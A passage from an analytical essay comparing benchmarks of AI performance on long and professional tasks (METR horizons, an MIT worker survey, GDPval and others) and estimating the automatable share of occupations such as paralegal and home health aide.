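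This probably explains most of the difference between the two estimates from METR's data, 2.0 and 1.08. It doesn't explain the MIT result, because the curves Mertens and colleagues fitted for each model in their survey were, with few exceptions, no steeper than the pooled curve. The fairest comparison is between single models, where the fall is about seven times as steep in the software tests as in the survey, instead of four times.

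The survey also has hardly any very short tasks, such as writing one command, which models almost never get wrong. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99, so this difference doesn't explain the steeper fall either.

Nguyen and Fithian let the slope vary with task length. In METR's data, tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for models as tasks that take 30, and difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But about 90% of the survey's ratings are for tasks of half an hour or more, where METR's curve is steep, so allowing for the varying slope widens the disagreement between the survey and METR's data.

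### Passing a test and satisfying a reader

Mertens and colleagues think a more important reason may be the kind of work. METR's tasks tend to have a definite right answer, such as finding a subtle bug, while most office tasks can be done acceptably in many ways. An automatic test can fail a program for one wrong line, and a longer program has more lines to get wrong, whereas a reader can overlook a weak paragraph. The MIT researchers present the network administrator's training plan as a good answer even though it lacks the quiz and reference guide. An automatic test for those items would have rejected it.

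Human judgment isn't always more lenient than automatic tests. METR reports that success rates for coding agents drop substantially when reviewers assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Code can pass its tests even if no team would want to maintain it. How strict readers are depends on how closely they look, and someone scoring five answers for a survey has less reason to look closely than someone who will have to use one.

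The two projects also define a long task differently. METR wants tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem. The survey has no such rule, so a manager's 20-hour task could consist of ten separate two-hour pieces, and a model that can do one of them can probably do the others.

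### What did the workers time?

METR times people on the same work that it grades. In the survey, the stated task length may include ungraded work. Computing tasks have an average stated length of 20 hours, yet the model answers each in at most 700 words, which a person could type in about 20 minutes. The rest of the time might go to thinking, since a two-page recommendation can rest on days of analysis. But it might also go to writing and testing code, waiting for colleagues or fixing problems as they arise, none of which the worker grades.

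If workers timed the whole job but graded only part of it, the survey compares success on a small piece of work with the length of a much larger one. For example, if the graded part of a hundred-hour task takes only four times as long as the graded part of a one-hour task, the survey's slope would be about −0.9, rather than −0.27, when measured against the length of the graded part.

Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have made their curve steeper, because it would hurt long tasks most. That is true if workers compared each 700-word answer with the full product they would normally deliver. If they judged it only as a short answer, the limit would make long tasks easier and the curve flatter. The survey can't show which they did. Having some of the workers write the answers themselves while being timed would help settle this.

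### Errors in lengths and ratings

Random errors in the stated lengths also flatten the slope, but to explain the whole gap with METR's pooled slope, the typical worker would have to be wrong by a factor of at least about 2.4, as calculated earlier. That is a lot of error to assume, because the middle 80% of stated lengths span a fifty-fold range and the true lengths would have to span only about a sevenfold one. Some of the spread is surely real, since designing a building takes longer than helping a patient to dress.

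Errors in the lengths don't have to explain everything, however, because erratic grading flattens the slope too, and with one worker per answer nobody knows how common it is. The table gives rough calculations of the true slope that would appear as −0.27 with different amounts of both errors:

| Typical error in stated length | Verdicts reversed at random | True slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | −0.27 |
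| Factor of 1.5 | 10% | −0.41 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 20% | −0.57 |
| Factor of 2 | 10% | −0.63 |
| Factor of 2 | 20% | −0.89 |

The two kinds of error multiply each other's effect, so moderate amounts of both can produce a steeper fall than either could alone. The bottom row comes close to the −1.08 from METR's pooled data, but not to the −2.0 for single models.

The large models' fitted success rate on five-minute tasks is 74%, which limits how noisy the ratings can be. If workers reversed 30% of their verdicts at random, even a perfect model would pass only 70% of the time. On these assumptions, workers can't have reversed much more than a quarter of their verdicts.

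The speed of progress offers another check, because errors in the stated task lengths can't hide improvement over time. Among leading models in the survey, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year. Over the same period, METR's horizons doubled about every four months, which at 0.6 per doubling is a rise of about 1.8 a year. Success in the survey therefore changes less with both task length and date, and errors in the stated lengths explain only the smaller change with length. Noisy ratings could explain part of both, but they could account for all of the slower progress only if workers reversed about a third of their verdicts, which is more than the limit allows. The most likely remaining reason is that models have really improved faster at software, where companies can train them on problems with automatic checks.

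Some errors in METR's measurements would make its curve too steep. Averaging only the successful attempts understates the length of hard tasks because it ignores the time people spent failing. More skilled people may also have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but couldn't test for the second problem without more data from METR. An error that multiplied every length by the same factor would change the horizons but not the slope.

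### Too few long tasks, and a possible plateau

Critics of METR's chart often point out that it is based on few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the later suite take 16 hours or more, and METR warned in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. Cotra adds that the times given for long tasks are more often guesses. The 12-hour horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

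METR has responded by adding tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite in January, the new horizons were generally within the earlier margins of error. The November update added much longer tasks. ErnestScribbler's analysis also suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

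The curve may still change shape for longer tasks, and a straight-line fit would not show the change. Nguyen and Fithian note that difficulty could level off beyond a day, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or climb more steeply.

Researchers also disagree about whether horizons will keep growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and argued in February that the data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. In their view, gains from larger models had already levelled off, and rapid progress in reasoning was hiding this. METR answers that an S-curve looks exponential in its early part, so small changes in the data can move the predicted plateau almost anywhere. Ge and colleagues accept that data alone can't rule out either possibility. Since then, the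 longest horizon has grown from about five hours to about a work week, roughly three doublings in under a year. This is strong evidence against an early plateau, but not against a later one. The dispute doesn't affect the length slope, because a model's success could fall steeply with task length whether or not the next model is better.

### What carries over to other occupations

Horizons don't carry over well, even to other work in the same field. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for research tasks that its staff give to agents. The agents completed 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.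 If results vary this much by kind of work inside one AI company, we can't infer much about work at a law firm from a horizon measured on software tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, using horizons at 80% success. The benchmark figures are converted from an index of many benchmarks and are not METR's own measurements. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of 80%, because the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon when the slope is −2.0 and about 1/24 of it when the slope is −1.0. If success falls less steeply with length on real research tasks than on benchmarks, part of the gap comes from the flatter curve rather than from weaker performance.

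Similar doubling times can be misleading, because the gain in success rate also depends on how steeply success falls with task length. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for software tasks is close to the 2.7 months that Mertens and colleagues found for office tasks, but the survey's curve is much flatter. On the figures for 2024 and 2025, a year of progress would raise the success rate on a software task from 50% to about 86%, and on an office task from 50% to about 60%.

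The steep fall probably does carry over to work that resembles METR's tasks, where each step depends on the last and a mistake shows up in the result. An accountant building a large financial model or an engineer sizing the parts of a pump does this kind of work, and METR's curve is likely to be a better guide to it than the survey average for their job family. The survey is the better guide for a letter or a short plan that a reader will accept or reject. A paralegal's week on a case includes both kinds of work, connected by records, deadlines and earlier decisions. Neither METR's tasks nor the survey's 150-word scenarios reproduce those connections.

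## Success by occupation on complete work products and in everyday use

Professional work usually draws on several files and produces a document, spreadsheet or drawing for someone else to use. The MIT survey's 700-word answers leave out most of this, and METR's tasks cover little besides software. Newer tests grade complete work products in dozens of occupations, and usage records show how well models do the tasks people choose to give them. So far, neither kind of evidence supports the survey's ranking of job families.

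### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from professionals' own work. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced for it. In one task, audio and video technicians must produce a one-page stage plot for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor for five musicians, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The task writers have an average of 14 years of experience.

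OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Experts from the task's occupation compare a model's deliverable with the professional's without knowing which is which, and each comparison takes over an hour. In the original study, three experts judged each of a model's three attempts at every task, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The score is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied. The blinding was imperfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

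Strict graders affect GDPval's comparisons between two deliverables less than they affect the survey's nine-point scale. A lawyer who dislikes most memos will give a model's memo a low score in the survey, but in GDPval the same lawyer compares it with another lawyer's memo and will probably be hard on both. However, a model's GDPval score also depends on the quality of the human's work, which may vary between occupations.

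Experts still disagree often. Two experts judging the same deliverable agreed about 71% of the time, with a tie counting as half agreement.

OpenAI gives the average task length as 7 hours, but a few very long tasks, including one of 605 hours, raise the average. The median across the full set is 4 hours. These times are uncertain. The task writers' estimates for the 220 public tasks have a median of 5 hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a later study of AI's energy use, used another set of expert times for the same tasks, with a median of 2.34 hours. This wide gap makes it more plausible that the MIT workers' estimates also contain large errors.

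### From 48% to 85%

Of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* gives the top model's score as roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best models' work on tasks like these is now usually at least as good as an experienced professional's.

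Newer models have been ranked mainly against each other. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which runs the GDPval tasks and converts blind comparisons between models into Elo ratings, as used in chess. It scored 1866, and the next two models, from Meta and Moonshot, were within 10 points, inside the margin of error of about 26. By the usual Elo formula, its 266-point lead over the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is rated 1600, means winning about 82% of comparisons between the two. The benchmark includes no human deliverables, so its ratings don't measure how far the leading models are ahead of the experts.

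Some of the early gap between models and experts came from poor presentation. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its slide decks had serious formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points. In the same tests, GPT-5 did best on plain text, and Claude did best on PDFs, slides and spreadsheets. Depending on the model tested, an occupation that mostly needs slides could therefore look harder to automate than one that mostly needs text.

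### Losing to an expert and being unusable

A deliverable can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human expert's. These experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including 3% that could have done real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. They judged 23% to be better than the human's work and most of the rest to be acceptable but weaker.

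GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If 29% of the losing deliverables were unfit for use, then about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit. It could therefore be described as matching experts 39% of the time or as producing usable work about 82% of the time.

Even a usable deliverable has to be checked. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task over if it isn't good enough:

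expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

For GPT-5, that is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes without the model, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast. The win rate has to reach about 28% before the attempt saves any time, and GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. At GPT-5.5's 84.9%, the same formula gives a little over twice the speed. With a perfect model it would give about 3.5 times, because the review still takes nearly two hours. The formula leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses, but it also underestimates the time saved, since people can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again.

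### Results by occupation

In the 2025 results, the strongest models came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did poorly in some other sectors. Patwardhan and colleagues show win rates by occupation only in a chart. Krishnan and colleagues read the win rates for nine occupations off a similar chart on OpenAI's website and sorted the occupations into bands. Lawyers were in the top band (50% or more), real estate brokers in the middle band, and nurse practitioners in the bottom band (below 25%).

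Exact figures for all 44 occupations are available for one model, GLM 5.2. Zeinali and colleagues ran it on the 220 public tasks and used a small Gemini model as the judge. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, about as often as experts agree with each other. GLM 5.2 won or tied on 128 of the 220 tasks (58%).

The scores for single occupations look very different from each other. GLM 5.2 matched the expert on all five tasks for recreation workers and on only one of five for registered nurses. For nurse practitioners, it matched the expert on four of five. But five tasks are so few that chance alone would produce a wide spread. The table compares the results with what chance would produce if GLM 5.2 had the same 58% success rate in every occupation:

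| Tasks won or tied, out of 5 | Occupations | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 15 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.9 |

The two columns are almost the same, so a ranking of occupations from the public tasks mostly reflects chance. The occupations may still differ in difficulty, since true differences of about ten points would barely show up with five tasks per occupation. A score of 60% on five tasks has a margin of error of about 43 points either way. With the full set of 30 tasks, the margin would still be about 18 points.

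Combining occupations into job families helps somewhat. The GLM 5.2 figures below give more weight to occupations that employ more people, and the last column repeats the MIT survey's success rates:

| Job family | Occupations tested | GLM 5.2 wins or ties | 95% range | MIT survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Care and Service | 2 | 96% | 87–100% | 65.5% |
| Computer and Mathematical | 1 | 80% | 40–100% | 55.6% |
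| Management | 7 | 79% | 62–92% | 56.0% |
| Architecture and Engineering | 2 | 69% | 38–91% | 55.1% |
| Community and Social Service | 1 | 60% | 20–100% | 61.5% |
| Legal | 1 | 60% | 20–100% | 49.8% |
| Protective Service | 2 | 60% | 21–99% | 64.9% |
| Business and Financial Operations | 6 | 57% | 38–75% | 55.6% |
| Sales and Related | 8 | 55% | 35–74% | 62.6% |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 5 | 46% | 28–66% | 57.4% |
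| Production | 1 | 40% | 0–80% | 67.9% |
| Office and Administrative Support | 5 | 38% | 16–62% | 63.9% |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 3 | 28% | 8–63% | 64.9% |

The two rankings don't agree. Their rank correlation is about −0.35, which could easily be chance with only 13 families. Some of the figures also depend heavily on single tasks. Registered nurses make up more than four-fifths of the weight for healthcare practitioners, so if GLM 5.2 had won one more nursing task, the family's score would have risen from 28% to about 45%.

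The two sources rank management and office support, which have more tasks, in opposite order. GLM 5.2 matched the expert on 27 of 35 management tasks but only 9 of 25 office tasks, while the MIT workers accepted more of the office outputs. One possible reason is that an order clerk's spreadsheet has right answers that a judge can check against the source files, while a manager's plan can be good in many ways. But if all 13 families had the same true success rate, differences at least this large would still occur about 12% of the time, so they may be due to chance.

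### The work that GDPval leaves out

OpenAI chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and then, within each sector, up to five occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation qualified only if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by their O*NET ratings, as digital. Patwardhan and colleagues say their budget didn't allow for more sectors or occupations.

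These rules produce a slightly odd list. It includes concierges, who are among the digital occupations with the highest total wages in real estate, but leaves out paralegals because other occupations in professional services are larger. Bricklayers are excluded because construction isn't one of the nine sectors, and they would also fail the 60% rule.

GDPval omits nine of the 22 job families in the MIT survey, including four of the five in which models did best: installation and repair, construction, healthcare support, and farming. It covers the fifth, production, only through factory supervisors. GDPval therefore can't be used to test the survey's most surprising result, that models do best on the text work of manual jobs.

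The public tasks correspond to 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks in the 44 occupations, or 14%. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) uses one of the public tasks to show how narrow a deliverable can be. In that task, a compliance officer has to design a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. The task ends when the tool is handed in, so it does not test the inspections and record-keeping that the officer would do with the tool.

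GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to people, personal data, company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who must talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right approach. In GDPval, someone has already made that decision. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

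### Longer tasks and stricter standards

Like the survey and the software tests, GDPval found that models do worse on longer tasks. The win rates of 2025 models were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily after that. The fall may understate how much the models' work worsens with task length, because win rates compare models with experts, who presumably also make more mistakes on long tasks.

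Success probably falls faster under an all-or-nothing standard. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested models on 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with the complete workbook it refers to. Experts wrote 791 criteria, about 11 per request, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its request. The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed on 38.3% of its attempts.

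A model can get a low score like that even if most of its work is correct. If it had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all 11 or so about 38% of the time. On a request with twice as many criteria, it would pass only 15% of the time. A reader who forgives one slip in ten would see little difference between the two workbooks. This is one way the same model's success rate could fall steeply with task length in one test and only gradually in another.

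The MIT survey left open whether a middling success rate means that models do some tasks reliably or do every task unreliably. Repeated runs of GLM 5.2 provide some evidence. Zeinali and colleagues compared two independent attempts at each of 220 tasks, and the verdicts matched for 171 of them (78%). If every task had the same chance of success, about 51% would have matched. If the outcome depended only on the task, all of them would have matched, apart from errors by the judge. Tasks therefore seem to differ a lot in difficulty, with some luck on each attempt.

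A new model can be better than its predecessor at long projects but worse at single deliverables. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the GDPval tasks, possibly because it took about half as many turns. On a private test of multi-week projects with thousands of source files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol.

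### Newer tests of professional work

Zeinali and colleagues released GDPWorks with their study to fill some of GDPval's gaps. It has 83 tasks and adds 36 occupations, including bioinformatics scientists, environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The tasks are longer, with a median of 4.0 hours against 2.34 for GDPval, and the typical one comes with six reference files instead of one. They report no model scores for it yet. The new occupations have only about two tasks each, so future scores will be better evidence about longer work in general than about any one job.

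GDPWorks and the added records for GDPval also include work by experts who used AI. On the GDPval tasks, experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, though the margin of error is wide enough that they may have saved no time. GLM 5.2 matched the deliverables of experts with AI only about half as often as those of experts working alone. As professionals adopt AI, matching an expert becomes harder, and a score against unaided experts becomes less useful for judging whether a firm still needs the person.

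APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, tests agents on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, using documents, spreadsheets and other office tools. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 75.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 second, with 73.5%. The margins of error are nearly 5 points, so their order is uncertain. All three professions are highly paid desk work, so the test is a poor guide to differences across the economy.

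The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) consists of real freelance projects, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer test that gives agents a brief request and a large workspace, cites a best score of 2.5% on the index in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval the same year. Freelance projects often involve video, 3D models or architectural drawings and tend to be longer, so the gap shows how much scores depend on the choice of work. Current models very likely do much better.

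The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra got 65% of the available marks on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small employer, but its tasks, unlike GDPval's, require models to find the context themselves.

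Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that choosing occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's revenue will come mostly from a few fields that can afford the best models. Their test covers 11 such fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12% at its launch. The sample is reasonable for tracking the strongest models but wrong for estimating how much of the economy's work models can do, because it consists of deliberately difficult work and excludes whole industries such as government and real estate. Strengths also vary by model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that GPT-6.2 Astra took the overall lead in late November but was weak at software engineering.

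### Success in everyday use

Researchers selected the tasks in all of these tests, whereas Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers tasks that users selected. For the January 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude read samples of transcripts and estimate whether each task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person.

The transcripts came from chats and from the programming interface, which businesses mostly use to build Claude into their own software. Estimated success through the programming interface fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours, and reached 50% at about 3.5 hours. In chats it fell more slowly, reaching 50% at about 19 hours. If the shorter and longer tasks typically take half an hour and eight hours, the slope for the programming interface is about −0.5, which is steeper than the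 MIT survey's −0.27 and much shallower than the −2.0 for single models in METR's tests.

Success rates differed little between kinds of work. In chats, Claude succeeded on about 70% of tasks that need less than a high school education and 66% of those that need a college degree.

Nobody asked the users whether the results were good. If a paralegal thanks Claude for a case summary and closes the window, the transcript looks like a success, even if the summary leaves out the client's earlier back injury. Model judges can also be far too lenient or too strict, as the comparison with the MIT workers showed. A model also estimated the human times, and random errors in those estimates would flatten the slope, as workers' errors do.

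Users' choice of tasks can flatten it too. People learn what a model is good at and tend not to give it a ten-hour task that they expect to fail. In this invented example, most short tasks are easy for the model and most long ones are hard:

| | One-hour tasks | Ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model (80% succeed) | 75 | 25 |
| Hard for the model (20% succeed) | 25 | 75 |
| Success if users submit everything | 65% | 35% |
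| Success if users submit all the easy tasks and a fifth of the hard ones | 76% | 58% |

Success falls by 30 points across all the tasks but by only about 19 across those that users submit. Users' choice of tasks also hides progress, because people give better models harder work and the measured success rate may hardly change.

Correction along the way has a similar effect. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the task correctly 35% of the time without correction. If a user spots every mistake and the model gets one more try at that step, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task succeeds 90% of the time. The success rate then depends partly on the user's skill. This could explain why success falls more slowly in chats than through the programming interface, where often nobody is watching. But people also use the two for different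 kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correction.

### Comparing the sources

| Source | What is graded | Judge | Standard | Occupations covered | Ranking of job families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | Answer of up to 700 words | One worker in the occupation | Usable without edits | 22 job families | Installation and construction near the top, legal last |
| METR | Completed software task | Mostly automatic tests | Passes the tests | Mostly software | None |
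| GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Finished files | Experts in the occupation | At least as good as an expert's | 44 occupations in 13 families | By sector: government, retail and wholesale near the top |
| GDPval tasks (Zeinali and colleagues) | Finished files | A language model | At least as good as an expert's | The same 44 | Personal care first, healthcare practitioners last |
| GDP.xlsx (Garre and colleagues) | Response to a spreadsheet request | A language model | Meets every criterion | 13 fields | None |
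| Remote Labor Index | Freelance project | People | A client would accept it | Freelance work | None |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Conversation or automated request | Claude | Task seems to have succeeded | Whatever users bring | Small differences by education level |

Success falls as tasks get longer in every source that reports results by task length. The rate of decline differs between sources and is steepest where a program checks the result.

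The sources disagree on which job families are easiest. Personal care scores well in both the MIT survey and GLM 5.2's results, but GLM 5.2's results for that family cover only concierges and recreation workers. The clearest conflict is over legal work, which comes last in the survey, while lawyers were in the top band in GDPval's early results and slightly above average for GLM 5.2. Comparing two deliverables mostly cancels out a grader's strictness, so this is evidence that the survey's low legal score comes partly from lawyers grading strictly, though it is weak because there are only five public tasks for lawyers.

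Success rates also seem to vary less between job families than they do with the model and the standard for success. In the survey, they range from 50% to 69% across job families. On the GDPval tasks, the best score rose from 48% in the original study to 85% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5's deliverables score about 39% if they have to match an expert's work and about 82% if they only have to be fit for use.

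## From task success to the automatable share of an occupation

An estimate of how much of an occupation's work a model could do has to combine success rates with the way workers spend their time:

automatable share = sum over tasks of (share of working time × part a model can attempt × success rate at that task's length)

Suppose a task takes up 20% of a worker's hours, a model could attempt half of it, and the output is usable 60% of the time. The task then adds 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.60, or 6 percentage points, to the automatable share.

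### Where 38% comes from

The MIT survey by Mertens and colleagues seems to give a figure of about 38% for the whole economy. In the survey, 62.6% of O*NET tasks passed the screen and workers accepted 60% of the outputs, and 0.626 × 0.60 ≈ 0.38. This is roughly the chance that a random O*NET task passes the screen and that a model from the survey then gives a usable answer to an example of it.

The 38% figure can't be read as a share of working time, because O*NET doesn't record hours and the calculation counts every task equally. Weighting by hours could raise or lower it. Two other problems make the figure too high. Many tasks that passed the screen are only partly text work, and if a model could attempt only half of the typical task, the figure would fall to 19%. The test instances also included all the necessary information, which someone in a real job has to collect. However, current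 models very likely succeed more often than those in the survey, which would raise the figure.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if past progress continues, models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the survey's tasks by 2030. Those rates would bring the crude figure to between 55% and 61%. Even a 100% success rate would bring it only to 62.6%, unless models also become useful for tasks that failed the screen.

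### A paralegal and a home health aide

The table applies the formula to two occupations. The hours, task lengths and attemptable parts are assumptions, chosen only to be plausible. The success rates start from the survey's figures for legal work (49.8%), which I treat as the rate for three-hour tasks, and healthcare support (68.0%), which I treat as the rate for one-hour tasks. I then adjust them by 0.17 in log-odds for each tenfold difference in task length, the slope the survey found within occupations.

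| Occupation | Work | Share of hours | Part a model can attempt | Length | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | Researching and summarizing records | 30% | 80% | 3 hours | 50% | 12.0% |
| Paralegal | Drafting letters and affidavits | 25% | 90% | 1 hour | 52% | 11.7% |
| Paralegal | Preparing trial materials | 15% | 50% | 30 hours | 46% | 3.4% |
| Paralegal | Meeting clients, calling witnesses, filing | 30% | 0% | – | – | 0% |
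| Home health aide | Writing care notes | 8% | 80% | 6 minutes | 72% | 4.6% |
| Home health aide | Planning meals | 4% | 50% | 1 hour | 68% | 1.4% |
| Home health aide | Bathing, dressing, cleaning, driving | 88% | 0% | – | – | 0% |

The automatable share is about 27% for the paralegal and 6% for the aide, although the model succeeds more often on the aide's tasks. A model that never failed would raise the shares to 54% and 8%. The aide's share stays low mainly because little of the job is text work.

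Task length makes little difference to the paralegal's total. With a slope of −1.08, as in METR's pooled software data, success would fall from 46% to 25% on trial materials but rise from 52% to 62% on letters, and the total would be 28%. The steeper slope mostly changes which tasks the model can do. It would greatly reduce the total in an occupation where week-long projects took up most of the hours.

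The time weights are the weakest part of such calculations. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model write time diaries for each occupation. Their comparison with diaries from real workers is reassuring about the general pattern, but a diary for the average paralegal doesn't describe one who spends the whole week on a single phase of a case.

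### Quality and the cost of checking

A model could do 27% of the paralegal's work to a minimally sufficient standard. Across the survey, 49.7% of outputs were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. If legal outputs follow the same proportions, the paralegal's share falls to about 22% when the work must be at least as good as an average worker's and 12% when it must be better.

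Checking reduces the benefit further, because the firm doesn't know in advance which outputs are usable. Suppose a person checks every output and redoes the failures from scratch. For every hour of work the model attempts, the firm saves the success rate minus the time spent checking, measured as a fraction of the time the work would take a person. The checking costs below are assumptions, except that 27% is about what expert review took in GDPval's calculation for GPT-5:

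| Checking time, as a share of doing the work | Paralegal's hours saved | Home health aide's hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 6% |
| 10% | 22% | 5% |
| 27% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 0% | 2% |

The time it takes to check a model's work probably varies a lot between tasks. An aide who was there can tell in seconds whether a care note is right. A paralegal may have to read most of the medical file to be sure that a case summary hasn't left out an old back injury, and that reading is most of the work of writing the summary.

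The table is also too pessimistic in one way, because people can fix many failed outputs. About 30% of the survey's outputs were useful after edits. If that holds for the paralegal and editing takes half as long as starting over, then with checking time at 27%, the saving rises from 12% of the week to about 21%. The share of hours saved can therefore be larger or smaller than the automatable share.

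### Succeeding on 60% of tasks, or 60% of the time

The formula gives the same automatable share whether a model always succeeds on 60% of tasks or has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task, but the two cases would be very different for an employer.

In the first case, the firm can learn which tasks the model does well, assign those to it, and largely stop checking them. In the second, any output could be one of the 40% that fail, so a worker has to check all of them and no task is fully automated.

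If a model has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at a task and the attempts are independent, three attempts raise the chance of at least one usable output to 94%. Somebody still has to recognize the usable output, which takes little effort for a program with good automatic tests but a lot for a legal memo. If the model instead fails the same tasks every time, trying again doesn't help.

Results from GLM 5.2's repeated runs on GDPval's tasks fell between the two extremes, so real firms will probably find some tasks they can hand over entirely and many they can't.

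### Which tasks disappear

If a model does 27% of a paralegal's work, a firm can't simply lay off 27% of its paralegals, since each of them also does some of the remaining 73%. Economists call this bundling. Its effect on pay depends partly on which tasks the model does.

Autor and Thompson (2025) assume in *Expertise* that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. If automation removes the tasks that need the most training, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it removes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for what is left, so pay rises and employment falls.

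Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost pricing and record-keeping and kept the counting and stocking. Their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

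To see whether this holds more widely, Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), a plain-language essay on the same work, reports that wages rose 18% when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation. The number of tasks mattered separately, and occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

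These are associations from the computer era. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that demand for an occupation's output grows more than proportionally when its price falls, but they acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms needed only so much accounting, rather than because few people were qualified.

The same task can also be expert work in one job and a chore in another. Proofreading is a minor task for a professor but a skilled one for an editorial assistant, so a model that proofreads well could raise the professor's pay and lower the assistant's.

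### Who gains within an occupation

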